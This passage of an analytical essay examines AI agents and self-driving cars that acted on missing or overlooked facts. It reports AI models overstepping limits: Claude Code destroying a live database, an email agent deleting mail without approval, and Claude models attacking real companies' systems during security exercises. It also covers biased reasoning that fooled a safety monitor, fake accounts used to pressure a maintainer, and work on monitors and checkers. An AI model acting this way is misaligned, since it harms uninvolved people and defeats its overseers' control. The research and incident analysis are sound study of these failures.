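| What the sensors registered | Herzberg's changing position | The woman's legs and the disturbed wheels |
| What the software represented | An object standing still or following its lane | A side impact with a person or small object |
| What was lost | Her movement across the road | Her position under the car |
| What the car did | Drove on | Pulled over |
| What it should have done | Brake | Stay put |

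In Tempe, the existing sensors located Herzberg in time, but the software also needed to connect her successive positions, and a fixed rule prevented it from doing so. An extra sensor would not have addressed this main fault. An engineer could find the rule by reading the code.

In San Francisco, the information about the pedestrian was spread across a camera, the brakes and the wheels, but the car's response depended on the lidar track. Better lidar coverage close to the car might have helped, and so might better use of the other signals. Using those signals better is harder than keeping a list of past positions, because no single signal proved that a person was under the car.

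Both cars also acted with more certainty than they had reason to. Software that switches an object's label between "vehicle" and "other" several times in a second can't identify the object, and a person who vanishes from the lidar's view at the moment of impact could be anywhere near the car. A belief state would have kept these possibilities open. The Uber car could then have slowed down while it gathered more data, and the Cruise car could have stayed put until someone checked.

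### A later case

In 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a similar mistake in San Francisco. A person on an electric scooter ran into the robotaxi, which was empty and had stopped, and fell to the ground right next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but didn't touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributed this to a software defect. A vehicle that was stopped, or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, could lose track of a person lying beside it and drive off. Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles and, within two weeks of the incident, had updated all those in use on public roads. As in the Cruise crash, the person was low on the ground and very close to the car when it started to move. The notice doesn't explain why detection failed, so the sensors may have had no view of the person, or the software may have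 dropped the data.

Other recalls are harder to connect to a missing feature. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. In June 2026, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,871 Waymo systems that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone. Either error could occur because the software lost track of the bus or the closure, or because it represented them correctly but chose the wrong response.

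## A coding agent that could not tell duplicates from the live system

A self-driving car has to work out its surroundings from sensor data, while a coding agent runs commands on a computer and reads the text they print. On February 26, 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the live infrastructure of an online course platform when it was supposed to delete only some duplicates. The platform's owner, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026).

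### Terraform and its state file

Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy a whole setup of servers, networks and databases. An engineer describes the desired setup in configuration files, and Terraform keeps a *state file* that lists the real resources it manages. The command `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the state file and lists the changes needed, `terraform apply` makes those changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes the resources listed in the state file.

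Terraform checks whether the resources listed in its state file still exist, but it doesn't search for resources missing from the file. An empty state file can therefore mean either that nothing exists yet or that everything exists and the record is somewhere else.

### How the deletion happened

Grigorev was moving a second website to AWS, where the course platform already ran. Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he put them in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one.

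Claude ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. Without the state file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began to create it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but it had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev told Claude to identify the duplicates with AWS's own command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison. He didn't notice that Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the older one. Claude then gave up on deleting the duplicates with the AWS tool and proposed `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform had created the resources, so it would be cleaner to remove them with Terraform too. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let the command run.

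It deleted the database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers. The database's automatic snapshots, which Grigorev had counted on as backups, disappeared too.

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| February 26, 10 pm | Work starts without the state file |
| 11 pm | `terraform destroy` deletes the live platform |
| Midnight | Grigorev pays for faster AWS support |
| February 27, 12:30 am | AWS finds a snapshot that he can't see in his account |
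| 10 pm | The database is back, about 24 hours after the deletion |

The database held two and a half years of course submissions, and one of its tables alone had 1,943,200 rows.

### A missing record, then the wrong one

The effect of `terraform destroy` depended entirely on which state file was in use:

| State file | What it listed | What the command would delete |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
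| From the cancelled run | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| From the old computer | The live platform | The live platform |

The first fault was a missing record, which left Terraform unable to distinguish existing infrastructure from infrastructure that had never been created. This did little harm, because creating duplicates did not change the originals and Grigorev was alerted by the long list of new resources.

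The second fault occurred after the missing record was restored. The older state file correctly listed the live platform, but Claude and Grigorev assumed that the command would apply to the duplicates, which the file could not have listed because it predated them. The command names no target, so its text was the same whether it applied to the duplicates or the live platform.

Claude itself had replaced the file, so it probably had some evidence that the target had changed. It is unclear from Grigorev's account whether Claude had also read what the file listed. Either way, `terraform plan -destroy` would have shown what the destroy command was about to delete. `terraform destroy` normally prints this list too and waits for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips the confirmation.

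### The owner's view of the blame

Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault. He had let the agent plan and execute changes, had never fully tested his backups, and had made the database too easy to delete. *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) also criticised the wide permissions he gave the agent and doubted that Claude had enough context to understand what the second website meant.

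*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the live platform would have survived if the older state file had not replaced the newer one. Claude's advice to keep the projects apart would probably have prevented both faults. If the new website had had its own setup, an empty state file would have been correct at the start, and running `terraform destroy` there by mistake could not have affected the course platform.

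Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared online storage, so every computer uses the same record. He reads each plan himself, and agents no longer run Terraform commands. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated job restores a backup to a new database and runs a query to test it. Shared storage addresses the missing record, and reading each plan could catch an incorrect record, while the other measures limit the damage whatever the cause.

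### Agents that could have looked

The FlappyBird agent had no feature for copper pipes and no action that would reveal one, so it had to ask an oracle. A language-model agent can usually look up the missing fact with a read-only command. Its description of the world when it acts therefore depends partly on what it has chosen to read, and a single query may be enough to distinguish two situations that need different actions.

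Such a query usually takes little time compared with recovering from the mistake it could prevent. A 10-second check that reliably prevents a 24-hour outage saves time on average if the chance of the mistake is above 1 in 8,640.

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why actions that change an agent's environment go wrong. Either the agent never acquired a fact it needed, or it received the fact and overlooked it. In one example, a user asks an agent to order the items on a checklist. The shopping cart already contains three other items, and the agent orders everything in it without checking the cart first. The order applies to whatever is in the cart, just as `terraform destroy` applied to whatever was in the state file.

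The researchers examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on each of two benchmarks. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, such as email and shopping, and ALFWorld describes household tasks in text.

| Main reason for failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Fact never acquired | 11 (36.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| Fact acquired but overlooked | 10 (33.3%) | 20 (66.7%) |
| Other | 9 (30%) | 2 (6.7%) |

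These shares are rough. With only 30 runs, the true share for facts never acquired on AppWorld could plausibly be between about 20% and 55%. A language model assigned the AppWorld labels, and Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing with Insights* that even the best model they tested on its own correctly attributed only 18% of the failures in their data. For ALFWorld, a simple script counted a fact as overlooked if the agent had seen the right object but not finished handling it, so the count could include agents that noticed the object and then planned badly.

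### How common the problem is

Other studies confirm that agents act on unchecked assumptions, but they categorize failures differently. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 3,100 runs of agents on long tasks and attributed 27.5% of failures to false assumptions, forgotten instructions and memory limits combined. That figure leaves out some failures caused by missing facts, which the study put in other categories. For example, it classed an agent that relied on an outdated description of a database as failing to detect a change in its environment.

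*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents tend to act before reading the files their task depends on, or to misread those files. In its file-management tasks, agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases.

Operating on the wrong target seems to be rarer in everyday use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions. Errors in operating the computer, such as using wrong paths or running tests against the wrong target, made up 2.87% of the episodes in which an agent failed its user. The agent corrected about a fifth of these errors itself, often because an error message exposed the mistake at once, but after a deletion such a message may come too late.

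None of these studies estimates how often agents destroy live systems, but individual cases continue. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes a later deletion to a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same name for different things.

### Checking before acting

Jiang and colleagues also built a remedy, ACCORD, which has the same name as the paper. It prompts the main agent to explore its environment and read content instead of guessing it. Before any action that changes something, a second agent rereads the record of the run and looks up missing facts with read-only queries. It then approves the action, or rejects it and gives the main agent the evidence.

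With GPT-5-mini, ACCORD raised the share of completed AppWorld tasks from 63.7% to 78.0% on the normal set and from 42.0% to 62.6% on a harder set. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, the share on the harder set rose from 73.4% to 84.2%.

Most of GPT-5-mini's gain on the harder set came from prompts telling the agent to look. The prompts alone brought its score to 60.4%, and the second agent added only 2.2 points, compared with 6 on the normal set. A prompt that only told the agent to explore at the start didn't help, probably because the agent could not yet know which facts it would need. Having the agent criticise its own proposed actions without new observations slightly lowered its score.

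*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a checker should look for evidence against an action, because a wrong action can pass every test meant to confirm it. Claude's case for `terraform destroy` shows the problem. Terraform had created the duplicates, so checking that fact would have supported the command. It would have been better to check whether the state file listed anything else.

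Their method, BlackSwan, has the agent predict what its action will achieve and list specific ways it could be wrong. Only then does the agent look for evidence, and a single confirmed suspicion blocks the action. The researchers also rebuilt ACCORD from its published description, since no code was available. These are the shares of tasks completed on AppWorld's harder set:

| Model | No check | Rebuilt ACCORD | BlackSwan |
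|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.4% | 63.5% | 84.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0% | 63.1% | 73.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.5% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 8.6% | 27.6% |

ACCORD lowered the scores of two models, so adding a checker doesn't always help. ACCORD's checker is instructed to approve an action if it can't tell whether the action is correct. In 53% of ACCORD's failures, the checker never queried the app where the mistake occurred, compared with 11% for BlackSwan.

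It also mattered that the agent listed its suspicions before looking for evidence. In a test with Qwen3.5-27B, looking for evidence against an action scored 5.6 points higher than looking for evidence in its favor when the agent fixed the list in advance, but only 0.1 points higher when it didn't.

The evidence for BlackSwan's advantage comes from its designers' own tests, all in simulated environments. On three of the four models, running the agent with BlackSwan cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as running it without checks. The most common remaining error was failing to make a required change, which is hard for a checker to catch because there may be no proposed action to examine.

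### An instruction lost in a summary

In Grigorev's case, the record the agent lacked was still on another computer. In a second incident that month, the agent lacked an instruction, which may no longer have been anywhere it would look.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to wait for her approval before acting. It started deleting emails anyway. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts, in which she described sending stop messages from her phone and then running to the computer to end the process.

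Yue blamed *compaction*. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session approaches that limit, the software replaces the history with a summary. Her small test inbox caused no trouble, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the summary left out her instruction.

The cause isn't certain. Yue had earlier deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she thought she might have missed some. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents compaction only as Yue's explanation. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after her stop messages, although it may not have received them in time.

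An experiment modelled on the incident shows that her explanation is plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a similar task and instruction in 100 sessions. The agent never deleted emails without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. The compaction summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

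When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, keeping the summaries and inboxes the same, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. The missing instruction therefore caused much of the harm. In at least one session, the summary had also misstated the request for suggestions as a request to delete emails, which may explain some of the rest.

Summaries seem to lose restrictions more easily than goals. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its files what it was asked to build, but a rule such as "don't touch this folder" may exist only in the conversation.

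Salle and colleagues also tested agents that had to rebuild a program without copying the original or using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the task's three rules against cheating, and the tenth omitted about two. For two of the models, task scores hardly changed with how often compaction occurred, so the loss was hard to detect from the scores. The agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules does not explain why they started.

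An agent that has lost a rule could ask the user, but *SWE-chat* (2026), the source of those 44 sessions, found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept the user's restrictions in a separate list and added it to each summary, which preserved over 90% of them. The 13 sessions with deletions after a restated instruction show that even this would not guarantee compliance. For actions such as deletion, a permission setting is safer. As Nolan notes, Claude Code lets users require their approval for chosen actions. Such a setting is outside the conversation, so a summary can't remove it, and the software can block a deletion even if the agent has lost the rule.

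## Models that treated the real internet as a simulation

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models acted against real organisations' systems during security exercises. Unlike Yue's agent, which by her account had lost an instruction, these models had been given false information. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

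The exercises were *capture-the-flag* challenges, which measure a model's hacking ability. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information, the flag, on a machine in a test network. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises, and the models worked without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers seven runs, each of which took roughly 10 to 34 hours:

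| Model | What it took the outside systems for | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded and changed user records | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
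| An internal research model | Other competitors' targets in a simulated internet | Broke into one organisation's systems and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that belonged to the exercise | Took control of a machine and read one person's details | The model used up its allowance of text |

Only two of the four models called the internet simulated. The models needed to know whether the systems they had reached were real and whether they had permission to attack them. The prompts wrongly indicated that the systems were simulated, and they left permission unclear because they never listed the systems in scope.

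### Two states with very different costs

The models' prompt described the exercise as sealed whether or not it was. Attacking is the task in a sealed exercise, but on the open internet it harms people who aren't part of the exercise.

Suppose the losses are the same as in the invented Cruise car example. Stopping in a simulation wastes the run, for a loss of 1, while attacking a real company causes a loss of 1,000. Attacking is then better only when the probability that the target is real is below about 0.1%. At the start of a properly sealed exercise, that probability is close to zero, so the model should attack. As the model sees more evidence that the target is real, stopping becomes the better choice long before the model can be sure.

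In the ambulance example, the dangerous action was the best one available to a car that couldn't tell the two states apart. Here, a model that seriously doubts it is in a simulation has a safe alternative that sacrifices little, and the aliasing regret never exceeds 1. A missing feature can therefore explain why a model attacks when it has no reason for doubt, but not why it continues after it has a reason.

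Researchers stopped Mythos 5's recorded run shortly after it had settled on its plan and asked for the probability that its target was real. It answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2% at most and pointed out that its next step was only to register an account. But the plan led to publishing the package, and with the losses above, even a 1% chance makes the expected loss from attacking about ten times the expected loss from stopping.

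A model that stopped at every sign that a system might be real would be useless in these exercises, though, because their designers include realistic details on purpose. A list of permitted targets would remove much of this difficulty, since the model would no longer have to infer what it is allowed to target from how real a system looks.

### Two accounts of the same incidents

Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 30, before it had found the fourth incident. It said the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were part of the exercise, since their prompts said they had no internet access. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. It was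 encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it realised its target was real.

By August 31, the company's view had changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still gave the false prompt part of the blame, but it also described two failures by the models. The September assessment examined both at length:

- *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing.
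- *Recklessness* means continuing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

The July account relied on the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out between actions. In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, but such text can leave out what influenced the model or justify a decision it has already made. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

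The two explanations require different fixes. If the models lacked a fact, correct prompts and sealed networks would be enough. If they had the fact and disregarded it, they may do the same elsewhere, even when nobody has made a configuration error.

### Rerunning a decision with different evidence

To separate these explanations, Anthropic's researchers used *resampling*, which works as follows:

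1. Cut the record of the run at a point just before an important decision.
2. Change something in the record, such as the evidence that a system is real.
3. Let the model continue from there many times, with another model simulating the computer's replies if the test covers several steps.
4. Count how often the model still takes the action, and compare this with reruns of the unedited record.

If the model acted because it lacked a fact, supplying that fact should change what it does. Heng's experiment with the hidden log entry followed the same logic, but here the researchers also checked what the model wrote about the evidence. If an edit changes neither the model's words nor its actions, the model may not have registered it. If only its words change, the model has registered the information without acting on it.

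These are the main results:

| Model | Change to the record | How often it carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Clearer evidence that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | None | 69% |
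| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model, on recognising a real company | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | A fictitious name in place of the company's | 100% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 0% |

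With the clearer evidence, Mythos 5 wrote that the internet might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it was no less likely to act. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

A model can write that something might be real without believing it. When the researchers asked afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, Mythos 5 acknowledged that they might in 17% of reruns with the clearer evidence and 10% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Even with the clearer evidence, then, the model may have remained fairly confident that it was in a simulation. A small chance of serious harm was still reason enough to stop, but the model may have underestimated the danger as well as disregarded it.

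The outright statement had a much larger effect. After reading the statement, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Its decision therefore depended on whether the target was real, but it seems to have needed near certainty before it would stop. Given the possible harm, a small chance that the target was real should have been enough.

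### A different missing fact for Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 already knew the company was real, so more evidence of this made almost no difference. It called the website real in its chain of thought, and when the researchers asked whether the company was real and operating, it said yes 89% of the time. It assumed it had permission because it could reach the site from the exercise and the fictional target had almost the same name.

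The evidence that did change Opus 4.7's behaviour was about authorisation, so it looks like the clearer case of a missing fact. Yet it could have noticed the gap itself. When the researchers asked who had given permission and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no such permission. In reruns of the key moments, it raised the question unprompted only 1.5% of the time. In another test, it gave an average probability of 25% that the company had no connection with the exercise. Jiang and colleagues' distinction between facts an agent never acquired and facts it overlooked doesn't quite cover this, because Opus 4.7 could have recognised that it lacked permission but didn't ask itself the question.

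### A lucky stop

The research model's assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while looking for it the model came across the public internet. The model did test whether this internet was real, spending about 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on the question, but wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. Much later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking that company.

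The July account described this as a hopeful sign, but the reruns make it look more like luck. In reruns starting from when the model recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each later batch of ten actions had the same independent chance, the model would have needed about 120 more actions to reach an even chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the decisions are independent. If they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

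Evidence that the company was real did affect the model's behavior, since the model never backed off when the researchers made the company look fictitious. But it backed off reliably only when they wrote the conclusion into its reasoning.

Part of what the model lacked was a way to stop, and offering it one worked better than giving it new evidence. The researchers told the model it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. It then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When they offered the same option during its long investigation of the internet, it gave up 40% of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 also lacked a working way to stop. In the original run, it tried to abandon its own broken task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the command from working.

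### The same evidence without the story around it

The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise the evidence at all. They took each result that Mythos 5 had received from the computer and showed it to a fresh copy of the model without the rest of the run. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%. For the period when the research model was investigating the question, fresh copies of it judged 66% of the results to be real, compared with 31% in the original run.

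The comparison isn't quite fair to the original models. The researchers asked the fresh copies directly, while the originals had to raise the question themselves. The originals had also read in their prompt that they had no internet access, which gave them good reason to doubt the first few signs that the internet was real. That reason should have weakened as the signs accumulated. If the odds against the internet being real start at 1,000 to 1, and each sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, ten independent signs bring the odds to about even.

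That calculation fails if the alternative is a perfect replica of the internet, because a perfect replica would produce every sign of reality too. No observation can then change the odds, as in the earlier case of two situations that memory can't distinguish. A model that allows for this possibility should stop, because it can't tell the two states apart and stopping is tolerable in both. Mythos 5 and the research model instead treated the replica as a fact and attacked.

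Anthropic suggested that its models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulations and the assumption is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that nothing was real. These episodes became less common as training went on, and the researchers found no single cause. However, a version of the model trained on more exercises in respecting boundaries, some with deliberately impossible tasks, showed less biased reasoning. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now regards leaving them out as a mistake.

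### Information that was present but faded

A reminder of the rules gave the most direct evidence that information can be in front of a model and still not guide it. The researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns Mythos 5 took between the message and the decision:

| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
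|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

In the compaction experiments, many summaries omitted the user's instruction. Here the reminder was still in the model's input, word for word, so a better memory would not have helped. Three turns of the model's own activity removed more than half of the reminder's effect.

The researchers also used tools that try to read a model's internal state. One tool found signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning. Such tools can produce convincing but false readings, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence. Mythos 5 was also more willing to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers described its answer as a private note (27% versus 13%), which is another reason to be cautious about its stated beliefs.

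Mythos 5's reasoning also misled the language model that Anthropic uses to monitor records for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning repeatedly stated that everything was simulated and the monitor therefore treated the actions as harmless. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

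### Newer models in a simulated version

To compare more models, the researchers built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

These rates probably overstate how often the models would do this in an ordinary exercise, since the program that ran the tests was designed to provoke misbehaviour. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. No amount of data from such tests can show whether they would have recognised the real internet and stopped, or called it a simulation too.

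Replaying the original records avoids part of this problem, because they contain real internet output. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns from the point where it had committed to its plan, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. But on the research model's record, Opus 5 went ahead almost every time. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were making single decisions in runs that another model had begun, so these results are weak evidence of what either would do from the start.

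### Evidence from outside Anthropic

In all of these experiments, a company assessed its own products and used language models to grade most of the results. Some independent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had its own incident in July 2026. AISI (2026) reported that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

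AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, so this kind of behaviour can occur without a misconfigured network. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI said in August that it did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

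AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the evaluation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they report that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This is stronger evidence that the model disregarded information than Anthropic's reruns provide, because in those reruns Mythos 5 mostly acknowledged only a possibility. The problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

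METR, an independent evaluator, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, with wide access to records and staff. In October, METR separately published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review used only Anthropic's internal risk report of August, so it is not an independent check on the reruns.

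### Limits stated as facts

In response to the false prompt, Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If a claim turns out to be false, the model has to work out what else might be false, and it may decide that the internet must be fake. An instruction not to use the internet applies to both a real internet and a simulated one, so the model doesn't need to know which it has reached. The fading reminder suggests that instructions won't always be enough. Anthropic has also added software that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to leave its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

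Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) also describes cases outside this type of exercise, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company considers these much less severe than the four incidents and reports minimal real-world impact. A request for a token or a fee is a sign that access is restricted, so Claude probably had the relevant information in those cases. Determining whether Claude disregarded the restriction or didn't recognise it as a limit would require reruns with the restriction stated more plainly.
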